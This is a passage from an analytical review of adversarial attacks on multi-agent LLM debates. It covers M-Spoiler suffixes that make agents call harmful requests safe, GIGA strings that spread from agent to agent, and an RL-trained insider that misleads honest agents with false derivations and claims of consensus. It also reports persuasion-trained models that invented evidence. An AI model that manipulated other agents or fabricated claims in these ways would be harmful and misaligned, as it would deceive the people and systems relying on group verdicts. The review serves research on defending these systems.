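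For grade-school arithmetic, the target answer was a fixed absurd number such as −1000. The models were too weak to solve these problems reliably, so the researchers couldn't measure how often an attack turned right answers into wrong ones. The arithmetic test therefore measures control over the output more than damage to the group's accuracy.

The textual entailment task seems to have the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues list 15 examples with the true label "entailment", but the first passage doesn't clearly entail the second in any of them. One passage gives an estimate of about 1,100 giant pandas living in the wild in up to 32 separate populations, and the statement to check is that there are 32 pandas in the wild in China. The correct answer is "not entailment", which is the attacker's target.

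If the other test items are similar, the attack pushes the agents toward the correct answer. That would also explain why Qwen2 and Llama3 usually gave the attacker's answer even without a suffix. The printed debate instructions for this task also ask the agents for the labels of a different task, on grammar. These problems don't affect the harmfulness results, but they make the entailment results poor evidence that a suffix can mislead a group.

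### Text that agents repeat to each other

M-Spoiler's suffix stays in the question. The other agents receive only the target agent's verdict and a short reason, which look like an ordinary reply. An attacker could also try to make the adversarial text itself spread from agent to agent.

*Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Generalizable Infectious Gradient Attack (GIGA). The attacker has access to only one agent's input, so GIGA searches for adversarial text that this agent will repeat in its own message. The next agent then reads the text and repeats it too, and the attack can eventually reach the whole group.

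Each agent must be very likely to repeat the text for it to survive a long chain of agents. If each agent repeats it with a probability of 90%, it survives ten agents in only 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per agent, it survives in 90%. The text also has to work alongside the different messages and documents in each agent's memory. Yu and colleagues found that existing attacks often failed to produce such text.

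GIGA and M-Spoiler both optimise text for contexts the attacker can't fully predict. M-Spoiler aims to make the target agent keep its answer when a peer contradicts it, while GIGA aims to make every agent copy a string, whatever its answer to the question. If an agent summarises a message in its own words, a GIGA string is lost, but a false reason from M-Spoiler's target agent can survive. Yu and colleagues report that GIGA could also get past a defence that rewrites prompts. If a language model does the rewriting, the same text may induce it to copy the string too.

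*Agents Under Siege* (Shahroz, Tan and colleagues, 2025) optimises attacks on networks with delays and limited bandwidth to work regardless of the order in which messages arrive.

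## Does a debate-trained suffix beat one trained on a single model?

Liu and colleagues compared M-Spoiler with ordinary GCG, which optimises a suffix only for the target agent's first reply. In the main test, they optimised both kinds of suffix on Qwen2 and paired Qwen2 with six partners, including another copy of Qwen2. M-Spoiler's debate-trained suffix had a higher targeted success rate with every partner, by 1 to 32 percentage points.

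### The gain depends on the partner

Untargeted success also includes debates that end without agreement, so if the targeted and untargeted rates describe the same debates, one can work out how often each outcome occurred:

| Qwen2's partner | GCG: "safe" / no agreement / "harmful" | M-Spoiler: "safe" / no agreement / "harmful" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 | 95.8% / 0.7% / 3.5% | 98.6% / 0% / 1.4% |
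| Llama3 | 72.9% / 17.4% / 9.7% | 96.5% / 2.1% / 1.4% |
| Llama2 | 25.7% / 42.4% / 32.0% | 57.6% / 37.5% / 4.9% |
| Mistral | 15.3% / 22.2% / 62.5% | 20.1% / 29.9% / 50.0% |
| Guanaco | 6.9% / 32.6% / 60.4% | 15.3% / 19.5% / 65.3% |
| Vicuna | 6.6% / 12.1% / 81.3% | 7.6% / 13.9% / 78.5% |

Debate training helped most when the other agent was one of the two Llama models. With Llama2 as the other agent and a single-model suffix, the pair agreed on "harmful" in 32.0% of debates. The same suffixes nearly always worked on two copies of Qwen2, so the target agent probably started most of these debates with "safe" and then switched to "harmful". With a debate-trained suffix, the pair agreed on "harmful" in only 4.9% of debates. The second-round loss is supposed to make the target agent persist in this way.

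The target agent mostly didn't show this persistence against Vicuna. Both agents still ended on "harmful" in 78.5% of debates, even though the suffix was optimised to keep the target on "safe". M-Spoiler's simulated opponent is a copy of Qwen2, and a target agent that withstands that copy's objections evidently doesn't always withstand Vicuna's.

With Guanaco, the debate-trained suffix produced more wrong verdicts but also more right ones, because fewer debates ended without agreement. An attacker who only wants to prevent the right verdict would therefore have done slightly better with GCG (39.6% versus 34.7%).

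### Other target models

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with each of the six models as the target. In the 30 pairs of different models, the average targeted success rate was 18.2% with GCG and 34.3% with M-Spoiler, and M-Spoiler did better in every pair. In pairs of identical models, the averages were 91.6% with GCG and 94.0% with M-Spoiler. GCG did better in one of those pairs, two copies of Vicuna, by 83.0% to 79.8%.

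For each model, the next table averages the rates over the five pairs in which it was the target and the five in which it was the partner, excluding pairs of identical models.

| Model | As the partner: GCG → M-Spoiler | As the target: GCG → M-Spoiler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3 | 45.9% → 75.2% | 3.6% → 15.5% |
| Llama2 | 29.0% → 55.7% | 5.6% → 16.7% |
| Qwen2 | 13.5% → 33.0% | 25.5% → 39.4% |
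| Mistral | 7.7% → 18.4% | 35.3% → 55.6% |
| Guanaco | 7.2% → 14.0% | 16.2% → 45.5% |
| Vicuna | 5.8% → 9.8% | 22.9% → 33.5% |

The attack's success depends heavily on which of the two agents the attacker knows. Qwen2 and Llama3 agreed on "safe" in 96.5% of debates when M-Spoiler had optimised the suffix on Qwen2, but in only 20.1% when it had optimised the suffix on Llama3. Suffixes optimised on Mistral succeeded more often than those optimised on Qwen2 with each of the four partners that both models were paired with.

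Liu and colleagues also paired Qwen2 with larger Llama models. M-Spoiler's success rate was 51.4% with the 13-billion-parameter Llama2, 60.4% with the 70-billion version and 89.6% with the 70-billion Llama3, while GCG reached 34.7%, 41.0% and 77.1% with the same models. They suggest that larger models may be more susceptible because training has made them follow instructions too readily. Their results give this little support, and a safer reading is that size alone didn't protect the Llama models. With M-Spoiler, the 70-billion Llama3 was somewhat harder to mislead than the 8-billion version, and the success rate was only 2.8 points higher with the largest Llama2 than with the smallest.

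### How much of the gain could be noise

The experiment on α also shows how much the rates vary by chance. α doesn't affect single-model suffixes, so the four GCG results in that experiment are in effect four runs of the same attack. With Llama2 as the partner, they ranged from 21.5% to 29.9%. A difference of 8 points between two attacks on the same pair of models could therefore be chance.

The gains with the Llama models are far larger than that. Across the four values of α, M-Spoiler scored between 49.3% and 57.6% with Llama2 and between 91.0% and 96.5% with Llama3, where GCG never exceeded 75.0%. The smaller gains with Mistral, Guanaco and the second Qwen2 also seem to be real, because M-Spoiler's worst result with each of these partners was better than GCG's best. Only the gain with Vicuna disappears, since M-Spoiler scored 4.9–7.6% and GCG 4.2–8.3%.

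Even if the difference between the two suffixes is real, both may have had little effect. Without any attack, Qwen2 and Guanaco agreed on "safe" in 2.5% of trials in one of the paper's tables and 9.2% in another. If the second figure is right, the single-model suffix (6.9%) didn't increase agreement on "safe" in that pair, and the debate-trained one (15.3%) increased it by about 6 points.

The comparison may also be unfair to GCG, because M-Spoiler uses more computation per iteration and the paper doesn't give a stopping rule for GCG. If GCG stopped the first time the target agent said "safe", its suffixes would have been optimised much less. Running GCG with the same total computation would help to settle this, although Zou and colleagues' experience with overfitting suggests that a longer search on one reply might not close the gap.

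### Which parts of the method matter

Nearly all of the improvement comes from simulating an opponent. Averaged over Qwen2's six partners, GCG succeeded in 37.2% of trials. M-Spoiler without the critical agent, the copy that picks the most stubborn objection, reached 48.5%, and the full method reached 49.3%. With Vicuna as the partner, removing the critical agent raised the rate from 7.6% to 13.9%. The average gain of 0.8 points is too small to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the critical agent improves the attack.

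Adding a third simulated round raised the average success rate further, to 55.8%, but most of the increase came from Mistral, where success rose from 20.1% to 47.9%. With Guanaco, success fell from 15.3% to 9.7%. The extra round also requires another run of the target agent for every candidate suffix, so some of the gain may again come from the extra computation.

The next table gives the average over the six partners for different suffix lengths and for other search methods. I-GCG is a more efficient variant of GCG that starts from a suffix prepared in advance, and AutoDAN here is the genetic-algorithm method.

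| Search | Single-model suffix | Debate-trained suffix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG, 10 tokens | 35.8% | 46.3% |
| GCG, 20 tokens | 37.2% | 49.3% |
| GCG, 30 tokens | 40.3% | 51.1% |
| I-GCG without the prepared start | 36.1% | 46.6% |
| I-GCG | 37.6% | 45.3% |
| AutoDAN | 46.0% | 49.1% |

A ten-token suffix trained on debate did better than a thirty-token suffix optimised on a single reply, so debate training mattered more than length here. The more efficient search methods didn't improve on GCG in this task.

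AutoDAN is the exception to the pattern. Ordinary AutoDAN beat the debate-trained version with both Vicuna (8.3% against 4.1%) and Mistral (9.4% against 5.7%), although the paper reports that M-Spoiler consistently outperforms its baselines. Debate training has the higher average only because of Guanaco, where success rose from 14.6% to 35.4%. Over the other five partners, the average was 52.3% without debate training and 51.9% with it.

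One possible explanation is that debate training mainly corrects a weakness of gibberish suffixes, which may work only in the exact context they were optimised in. Readable text could already be less sensitive to context. This would also explain why ordinary AutoDAN did about twice as well with Llama2 as ordinary GCG (52.3% against 25.7%).

If so, part of M-Spoiler's advantage may not come from debate. Its search tests each suffix in two contexts, and almost any second context might reduce overfitting, just as OPUR's suffixes improved when the search used several runs of the same agent. One could separate the two effects by replacing the opponent's objection in the simulation with an unrelated message of the same length.

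The advantage also shrank when the researchers moved the debates to CAMEL AI, an open-source framework for building groups of agents. With Llama3 as the partner, GCG succeeded in 58.9% of trials and M-Spoiler in 67.7%, a lead of 9 points instead of 24.

### Other tasks need a comparison with no attack

Liu and colleagues ran the same six pairs on seven tasks and also measured how often each pair gave the attacker's answer with no suffix. These are averages over the six partners:

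| Task | No attack | GCG | M-Spoiler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 1.5% | 37.2% | 49.3% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 10.8% | 85.3% | 94.1% |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 31.7% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 63.3% | 76.4% | 80.2% |
| Equivalent questions (QQP) | 33.6% | 71.5% | 87.1% |
| Algebra | 11.8% | 68.5% | 77.4% |
| Arithmetic, answer −1000 (GSM) | 0% | 19.0% | 34.0% |

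M-Spoiler has a higher average than GCG on every task. Outside the harmfulness task, GCG scored higher on two pairs, the one with Llama3 on entailment (100% against 97.9%) and the one with Guanaco on equivalent questions (73.3% against 68.1%).

The high success rates on the entailment task mostly reflect how often the pairs gave the attacker's answer without any suffix, which was in 63.3% of trials. M-Spoiler added 17 points to that, and GCG added 13. With Guanaco, GCG's 70.8% is the same as the rate without an attack, and with Vicuna the single-model suffix lowered the rate from 32.5% to 31.3%. Since the labels for this task also seem to be wrong, its results provide very little evidence of harm.

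On QQP, the pairs also gave the attacker's answer in a third of trials without an attack. M-Spoiler raised that rate by 53 points and GCG by 38, so both attacks clearly worked. If a suffix never turned a wrong answer into a right one, M-Spoiler changed about 81% ((87.1 − 33.6)/66.4) of the answers that would otherwise have been right, and GCG about 57%. These estimates are rough because the no-attack rates appear to come from 120 trials per pair and the attack rates from 48 or 144, so the questions may have differed.

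The grammar task also has a labelling problem. The instructions to the simulated opponent imply that the attacker wants the answer "unacceptable". One appendix is consistent with this, but another gives the goal as making agents accept an ungrammatical sentence. The paper lists "Himself is understood by Rutherford" and "Sharon came the room" among the acceptable sentences, but an agent that calls them unacceptable is right. The near-perfect success rates may therefore show that the attack controlled the agents' output without showing that it made them less accurate.

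Film reviews give cleaner evidence because the pairs rarely called positive reviews negative without an attack. M-Spoiler made them do so in at least 77% of trials with every partner. GCG, which trains the suffix on a single model, was almost as effective with most partners, reaching 98–99% with Llama3, Mistral and the second Qwen2, so simulating a debate added little in those cases.

### Does the partner yield to the argument or to the suffix?

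These success rates don't show whether the target agent persuaded its partner or the suffix misled both. In its QQP example, the paper attaches the suffix to the second question and presents that text as the task for the whole group, which suggests that the partner reads the suffix too.

The pairs of identical models are stronger evidence that both agents read it. Suppose only the target agent did. Its partner would then be an ordinary honest agent, and a model that resists persuasion by other models should usually resist persuasion by a copy of itself. The GCG results show the opposite:

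| Partner | Suffix from one of the other five models | Suffix from the partner's own model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 0.7–9.0% | 83.0% |
| Mistral | 2.3–15.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 2.3–27.8% | 95.8% |

A Vicuna agent almost never agreed with a different model on "safe", but it did so with a second Vicuna in 83.0% of debates. The obvious explanation is that its prompt contained a suffix optimised on Vicuna's weights. A model might also find its own style of argument more convincing, but that effect would have to be very large to explain the gap.

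The arithmetic results support the same conclusion. Two copies of Qwen2 agreed on −1000 as the answer to a word problem about how many trees a school planted in 88.3% of trials with M-Spoiler, while pairs of Qwen2 and another model did so in 16–32%. No short argument for −1000 should persuade an honest agent that often, especially since the number of trees can't be negative.

In pairs of identical models, the suffix most likely misleads both agents, so we can learn little about persuasion from those results. The large gains with Llama2 and Llama3 are harder to interpret, because those partners may have been easy to persuade or suffixes from other models may have transferred to them well. The target agent's messages probably contributed to at least some of the wrong verdicts, since the partner in the identity-theft debate first answered "harmful" and switched later.

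One could estimate how much each cause contributes by taking the debates Liu and colleagues have already run and checking what the partner would answer to the suffixed question before reading any messages. If it would already answer "safe", no other agent persuaded it.

Whether debate helps or hurts a group's accuracy can depend on how many of its agents are misinformed. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave misinformation to none, one, two or all three of the Llama-3.3-70B agents in a group and compared debate with answers the agents produced separately. On ETHICS, a set of moral judgments, debate with one misinformed agent reached 67.5% accuracy, about 20 points below the 87.7% for separate answers, because the false information spread through the discussion. With two misinformed agents, debate did better than separate answers, by 56.1% to 35.1%. Debate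 also did better on complex factual questions when all three agents were misinformed, by 40.1% to 31.3%.

If a suffix works in a similar way, debate would make things worse when only the target agent reads it but could correct some of the damage when every agent does. M-Spoiler's results don't include a condition without discussion, so we can't tell from them which of these happened. Even with misinformation, the effect varied by task. On the factual questions, a debating group with one misinformed agent scored only about 4 points lower than agents answering separately, a difference that could be due to chance.

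Experiments by Nilayam and colleagues and by Ju and colleagues show that one agent's messages can be enough to sway the others, since the adversaries in both reach the other agents only through their replies. It is unclear how much of M-Spoiler's success also comes from messages alone.

### Suffixes without the target model

Liu and colleagues tested transfer directly by using suffixes optimised on Qwen2 when neither model in the pair was Qwen2. GCG never succeeded, and M-Spoiler succeeded in only 4–6% of trials.

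Each pair combined Llama3 with Vicuna or Guanaco, which mostly resist even when Qwen2 takes part in the debate. One resistant member is enough to stop the attack, however well the suffix works on Llama3. These low rates are therefore weak evidence that the suffixes barely transfer or that the attack needs the target agent's persuasion. A pair of Llama3 and Llama2 would have been a much better test.

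It is also unclear whether M-Spoiler had any effect on these pairs. If each rate comes from 144 trials, as in the main test, one represents six debates and the other nine. The paper doesn't report how often these pairs output "safe" with no suffix, and its two estimates for Guanaco with Qwen2 differ by more than 6 points. GCG failed completely, which suggests that the pairs rarely output "safe" on their own, but these results are weak evidence that M-Spoiler transfers better.

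Results for an attacker who knows both agents are also hard to interpret. With Qwen2 and Llama2, the extra knowledge raised M-Spoiler's success rate by less than 5 points and GCG's by less than 2. A search that used both models' weights should find a suffix that works on both far more often. GCG's small gain suggests that it still optimised the suffix on Qwen2 alone. If so, M-Spoiler has not yet been compared with the obvious alternative, a GCG search that adds up the losses of both agents.

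### People reject most of the replies

Liu and colleagues found that their ten participants agreed with about 30% of the replies that called two equivalent questions different. They conclude from this that the attack can mislead people too, particularly when the question is subtle.

The study doesn't show that the replies misled anyone, because it didn't ask a second group the same questions without the replies. In the paper's own example, one question is about how to become fluent in English and the other includes "I want to improve my English". The reply's argument, that improving isn't the same as becoming fluent, is reasonable. The label "equivalent" comes from the dataset, and some participants may have disagreed with it before reading any argument. Without an attack, the models called such pairs different in about a third of trials.

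The more informative result is that participants rejected nearly all the replies that called harmful requests safe. Someone reading the transcript of a harmfulness debate would probably notice that the target agent's reasons make no sense, so human review could catch this form of the attack even though the partner agent doesn't object.

### The models and the judge

The agents in these experiments are small by current standards. Most have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the largest has 70 billion, and all date from 2023 or 2024. Newer models may resist both kinds of suffix, as the commercial models in Hofer and colleagues' tests mostly did. M-Spoiler's relative advantage might not hold for them either. Ju and colleagues attacked the more recent Qwen3.5-9B, but compared their insider with five other persuasion attacks, not with M-Spoiler.

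The judge, Llama3-70B, is a smaller concern because the replies are short and leave little to interpret. However, it is instructed to count a refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", as a verdict of "harmful", so an agent that refuses to assess the request is scored as correct. This probably makes both attacks look slightly weaker than they were, especially against models that refuse often.

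## Can the adversary's arguments be optimised instead of a suffix?

An attacker can optimise the arguments themselves without access to any honest agent's weights. M-Spoiler's search scores only the target agent's replies, so it doesn't measure which replies would change a partner's answer. Ju and colleagues use that information to train an insider, the small model Qwen3-4B, to argue for one wrong option in a multiple-choice debate. In the main experiment, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%.

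### A debate as a series of decisions

In every round, the insider sends a message and declares an answer, based on what it has read so far. The honest agents' replies then create the situation for its next message. Ju and colleagues treat this as a sequential decision problem, in which the insider should maximise the expected sum of its rewards over the whole debate:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward in round t, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The formula uses an expected value because all the agents sample their words, so the same message can lead to different debates.

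The sum covers the whole debate because a message can affect the outcome long after it is sent, for instance when an agent it persuades goes on to persuade the others.

In the debates, the insider always declares the wrong option it was assigned, so training changes only its arguments. It sends three messages, and the honest agents read the last one before they submit their final answers.

### A simulator of the honest agents

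Reinforcement learning works by trial and error and needs thousands of debates, but the attacker can run only a limited number with the real group. Ju and colleagues therefore trained a simulator, which they call a world model, to imitate the honest agents. The simulator has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 138,336 replies by the 9-billion-parameter honest agents, taken from 11,528 logged debates. It reads everything an honest agent would, including the system prompt, and writes the argument and answer that this agent would probably give. The attacker can rehearse entire debates with three copies of the simulator in place of the three honest agents.

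The real agents sample their replies, so they don't always repeat their own answers. After the first round, a second sample from the real model matched the recorded answer in 84.7% of cases, and the simulator matched it in 82.7%. On the turns where an agent changed its answer, which matter most to an attacker, the second sample matched 67.6% of the time and the simulator 65.5%.

The researchers also tried a predictor that resembles the opinion models. It stored each agent's probability for every option and updated it using the previous probabilities, the peers' answers and a rating of how strongly each message supported each option. It was right in 76.3% of cases, no more often than a rule that predicts the previous round's most common answer. On turns where the agent changed its answer, it was right 45.4% of the time. Evidently, much of what makes an agent switch is in the text of the argument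 and is lost when the message is reduced to a score for how strongly it favours an option.

### The reward

Let Φ be the average probability that the three honest agents give to the insider's option. After each message, the insider's reward is the change in Φ. At the end, the insider also receives +1 if the honest majority chose its option, −1 if the majority chose the right answer, and 0 otherwise. Small penalties discourage garbled or overlong text.

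Suppose Φ is 0.05 after the agents' first answers, then 0.35, 0.30 and 0.70 after the insider's three messages. Ignoring the slight effect of γ, the messages earn 0.30, −0.05 and 0.40. These add up to 0.65, the difference between the last and first values of Φ, so the insider gains nothing by moving an agent that later moves back. The +1 for winning the final majority brings the total to 1.65. If the insider received only that +1, training would have no direct signal that the second message was counterproductive.

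M-Spoiler's loss can be low even if the target agent persuades no one. By contrast, an insider that persuades no one gets no reward from changes in Φ and loses a point if the majority is right. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) similarly rewards a persuader with a single listener for both the final outcome and shifts in the listener's beliefs along the way.

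### How the insider learns

To create preference pairs for training, the untrained model writes several arguments for the same point in a debate, and the simulator predicts how likely each one is to make the honest agents choose the insider's option. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-ranked arguments more likely and the lower-ranked ones less likely.

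Reinforcement learning then trains the insider over 6,400 simulated debates. After each batch, it raises the probability of messages that earned more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that earned less.

In the last stage of training, the insider takes part in 2,882 debates with the real group. At each turn it writes eight candidate messages, and the simulator ranks them. A second round of DPO trains the insider to prefer the highest-ranked message to the lowest. During the attack, the simulator again ranks eight candidates, and the insider sends the one with the highest predicted effect. Ju and colleagues call this step "planning", although it predicts only one round ahead.

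| Insider | Honest agents' final accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained model with the adversary's instructions | 61.0% |
| After the first preference training | 57.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.4% |
| After the second preference training | 31.9% |
| Fully trained, with planning | 25.4% |

The second stage of preference training had the largest effect, 13.5 points. Before that stage, planning would have lowered accuracy from 45.4% to 34.6%. Afterwards, a single unselected message lowered accuracy below 34.6%, so the insider had learned to write the kind of message that planning would have selected.

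The contribution of reinforcement learning is less certain, because the evidence comes from a single training run and the gains were uneven. A fifth of the way through, the insider was slightly worse than at the start, at 58.1% compared with 57.1%. Another run, which skipped the first preference training, reached 50.6% at its first checkpoint and ended at 51.7%.

### What the debates showed

The test used 400 questions that were not used in training, all from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU question set. The group, which included three Qwen3.5-9B agents as its honest members, debated each question three times with different random seeds.

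Planning without training was a weak attack. When the untrained model used the simulator to choose among eight candidates, accuracy fell only to 55.2%. The best-of-N selection of Amayuelas and colleagues did almost as well, leaving accuracy at 57.8% in the same debates, although its judge had no information about these particular listeners. Even a good simulator can't help much if all the candidates are unpersuasive.

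The group also loses whatever help an honest fourth member would have given. The untrained adversary withholds that help too, and it lowered the group's score by 7.9 points, so most of the 43.5-point fall must come from what the trained adversary learned to write.

The insider mostly won the group over to its own option rather than just confusing it. The published figures imply that the honest majority chose that option in 68.5% to 74.4% of debates. The researchers had picked it at random from the wrong options, usually nine, so without an attack it would have received only a few percent of the answers. An attacker who could choose the most plausible wrong option might succeed more often.

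The attack also worked on four sets of questions the insider had never seen, covering common misconceptions, graduate-level science, logic and medicine, where accuracy fell by 38 to 53 points. A language model that read the finished transcripts identified the trained insider less often than it identified any of the other adversaries.

### A game with no right answer

Ju and colleagues tested a second insider in the game where agents try to gather at one number. Three honest agents start at random positions between 0 and 20 and have ten rounds to meet. One is told to be stubborn, one to be suggestible and one to be neutral. The insider's reward increases with the distance between the two honest agents furthest apart, and the insider loses a point or slightly more if the honest agents meet. It learns both what to say and which position to declare, without preference training or planning.

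The honest agents met in 46% of games without an attack and in 14% with the trained insider. But much simpler adversaries also did a lot of damage:

| Insider | Games in which the honest agents met |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45.8% |
| Instructed to prevent agreement | 32.4% |
| Declares random positions | 30.4% |
| Always declares the end of the line farthest from the others | 24.4% |
| Learns positions only, with another model writing the messages | 23.2% |
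| Learns messages and positions together | 14.0% |

The rule of always heading for the far end achieved about two thirds of the full effect. Learning what to say probably does help, but the gain of about 9 points is much smaller than the gain from training in the debates. This makes sense because the attacker only has to keep three agents apart, one of which is reluctant to move anyway, whereas in a debate it has to bring at least two of them to the same wrong answer.

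### What the insider learned to write

The insider's messages combine a false derivation with confident assertions and claims that the group already agrees. In the debate about the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the insider wrote 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 12, dismissed the other options as incorrect, and announced the "final consensus" in the first round, before any agent had read another's answer. Its message repeats the total or the letter of its option seven times.

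The honest agent that gave in was a neutral one. It wrote that it agreed with the insider's calculation and that this contradicted its earlier choice of 10. It explained that Python's sum function adds the numbers, but never added them itself. One of its honest peers had set out the same sum without stating the total in its argument, so only the insider had shown a calculation with a result.

In another debate, the agents had to find the smallest value of β for which the solution of a differential equation has no minimum. The right answer is 2, but the insider argued for 1. It gave the roots of 2r² + 3r − 2 = 0 as 1 and −2. Substituting r = 1 gives 3 instead of 0, so 1 can't be a root (the correct one is ½). The insider then went from "analyzing the derivative" to β = 1 without any calculation. All three honest agents submitted 1 as their final answer.

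Ju and colleagues didn't test the techniques separately. The derivation probably accounts for most of the effect, since false solutions were also the most effective messages in Hao and colleagues' experiments. The claim of consensus may help too, since agents follow the majority, but here the agents could see from the transcript that the claim was false.

The insider is instructed to mislead, but a reward for changing beliefs can produce fabrication even without such instructions. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and its reward was the increase in a simulated juror's belief in conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a sceptical juror, training Qwen3-4B raised the average increase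 in belief from 0.49 to 0.86, and the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six.

Wei and colleagues also measured which tactics were associated with larger shifts in belief. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing evidence and pressing the juror to update ranked near the top, but so did logical appeals. The reward doesn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training reinforces whichever are easiest to find. An insider defending a false answer has fewer honest tactics available.

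### Persuaders trained on one listener

Other researchers had already trained models to persuade a single listener. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) rewarded a model for shifting a listener's agreement with a controversial claim. The persuader's prompt included a separate classifier's estimates of how far the listener agreed with various counterarguments. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different Ju), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, generated messages with eleven psychological techniques, such as appeals to authority and repetition. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the messages that had convinced a listener of a false fact. In *GOODLIAR*, Kim and Cho used reinforcement learning to write deceptive texts that undermine a model's grasp of mathematical or philosophical truths.

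The strongest rival in the debates was P-RL, a persuader that Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning for *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026). It reasons privately before each message and has no length limit. Ju and colleagues put all but the *GOODLIAR* persuader into their debates, along with the two best-of-N methods:

| Adversary | Honest agents' final accuracy |
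| --- | --- |
| None | 68.9% |
| *ToMAP* | 60.1% |
| Best-of-N, as in Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% |
| Best-of-N, as in Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% |
| Psychological techniques, Ju, Chen and colleagues | 53.5% |
| P-RL | 42.8% |
| Trained insider | 25.4% |

*ToMAP* did about as well as the untrained Qwen3-4B. In Han and colleagues' own tests, it had moved listeners by 17.5 points on average, compared with 12.5 for the much larger GPT-4o. Those tests covered matters of opinion, and skill at arguing about opinions doesn't seem to carry over to questions with a right answer.

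### Why the lead over P-RL is hard to interpret

The insider's 17-point lead over P-RL doesn't show that training against a group works better than training against one listener, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. The insider is a larger and newer model (4 billion parameters, Qwen3) than P-RL (3 billion, Qwen2.5). It was trained on MMLU-Pro, the source of the test questions, whereas P-RL was trained on TruthfulQA. The insider also trained against the same honest agents it faced in the test, first through the simulator and then directly, whereas Ju and colleagues used P-RL as its developers released it.

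They reran the comparison on three sets of questions, with equal limits on message length and no private reasoning. In the "one message" columns, each adversary sends the first message it writes. In the "planning" columns, each uses the simulator to choose among eight candidate messages. The figures are the honest agents' accuracy.

| Questions (accuracy without attack) | P-RL, one message | Insider, one message | P-RL, planning | Insider, planning |
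| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (68.9%) | 46.4% | 31.9% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| TruthfulQA (65.6%) | 28.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| MedQA (84.0%) | 56.0% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 33.7% |

On TruthfulQA, P-RL and the insider are about equally effective, but the test had only 50 questions because P-RL had trained on most of the others. On the medical questions of MedQA, which neither had trained on, the insider leads by 11 to 12 points. The training domain can't easily explain that lead, but the insider's newer base model and its familiarity with the group still could.

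Planning also made P-RL 8 to 11 points more effective, so a simulator of the group helps even a persuader that was trained on a different target.

The training budgets are also hard to compare. P-RL used about 52,000 live episodes, and the insider only 2,882 live debates. But the insider also needed logged debates for its simulator and thousands of simulated ones for practice, and a debate with three listeners yields more information than a conversation with one. Ju and colleagues report that about 3,000 logged debates would have been enough for the simulator, because a second simulator trained on that many was as good as the first at choosing among finished messages. However, they didn't train a new insider with it.

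One could isolate the benefit of group training by training one persuader on a single honest agent and another on all three, using the same base model, questions and budget. The benefit may be small. The reward is an average over the listeners, and planning scores each listener separately, so much of the insider's skill could consist of convincing individuals with one message. However, a persuader trained on a single listener can't learn how converted agents influence the rest.

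### How far the set-up helps the insider

One of the three honest agents is instructed to be extremely suggestible, but this can't account for the whole result. The three agents' overall accuracy was 25.4%, so even if the suggestible agent was wrong in every debate, the two neutral agents averaged only 38.1%. If all three agents are about equally accurate without an attack, the neutral ones lost at least 31 percentage points.

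But the suggestible agent may have helped to convert the neutral agents. Once it adopts the insider's answer, each neutral agent reads two messages in favour of that answer and one against. In the arithmetic debate, a neutral agent switched without this extra pressure, after reading two right answers and one wrong one, but that is only one example. Debates with three neutral agents would show how often this happens without a suggestible agent.

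The debate format also favours the insider. Honest agents must reply with one to three sentences and an option letter, which leaves little room to check a derivation. The insider doesn't keep to that limit. Its message about the sum is about ten short sentences long, and its messages on MedQA averaged 118 words. Software that cut every argument off after three sentences might weaken the attack without affecting the honest agents.

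Longer reasoning might also help. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models that think before they reply are more likely to keep an initially correct answer to a factual question. An agent that worked through 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 before answering would probably have noticed the error, but it might still miss a subtle one in a long proof.

The insider's knowledge of the honest agents' system prompts seems to matter less. When Ju and colleagues reworded the debate rules in those prompts without retraining the insider, accuracy under attack was 28.9% with one wording and 27.6% with another, only slightly above the original 25.4%. However, the agents' personalities stayed the same in this test, and the simulator still had access to them.

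In the number game, the researchers also trained a simulator that had to infer each agent's personality from its behaviour. It predicted only 29% of first moves, compared with 59% for a simulator that knew the personalities, but from the second round on the gap was within three percentage points. An attacker with enough transcripts could probably do without the prompts in that game, where a stubborn agent is easy to identify because it barely moves. Nobody has yet trained a debate insider under the same restriction.

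## Is a group harder to mislead than a single model?

Whether a group is harder to mislead than a single model depends on the attack and on which single model is used for comparison. A group can outvote a manipulated member or argue it back to the right answer, while a model working alone has neither protection. But a group also gives the attacker more models to mislead, and a misled member can mislead others.

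### Pairing a harmful model with a harmless one

Early evidence in favour of groups came from *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, 2024). The researchers took 100 opening messages from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies and gave them to pairs of models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3 families. They prompted some agents to be harmless and others to be harmful. The agents replied, read each other's replies and revised twice. A classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive:

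| Agent | First reply | After two revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful Llama 2, revising alone | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Harmful Llama 2, debating a harmless Llama 2 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Harmless Llama 2, debating the harmful one | 0.28 | 0.36 |

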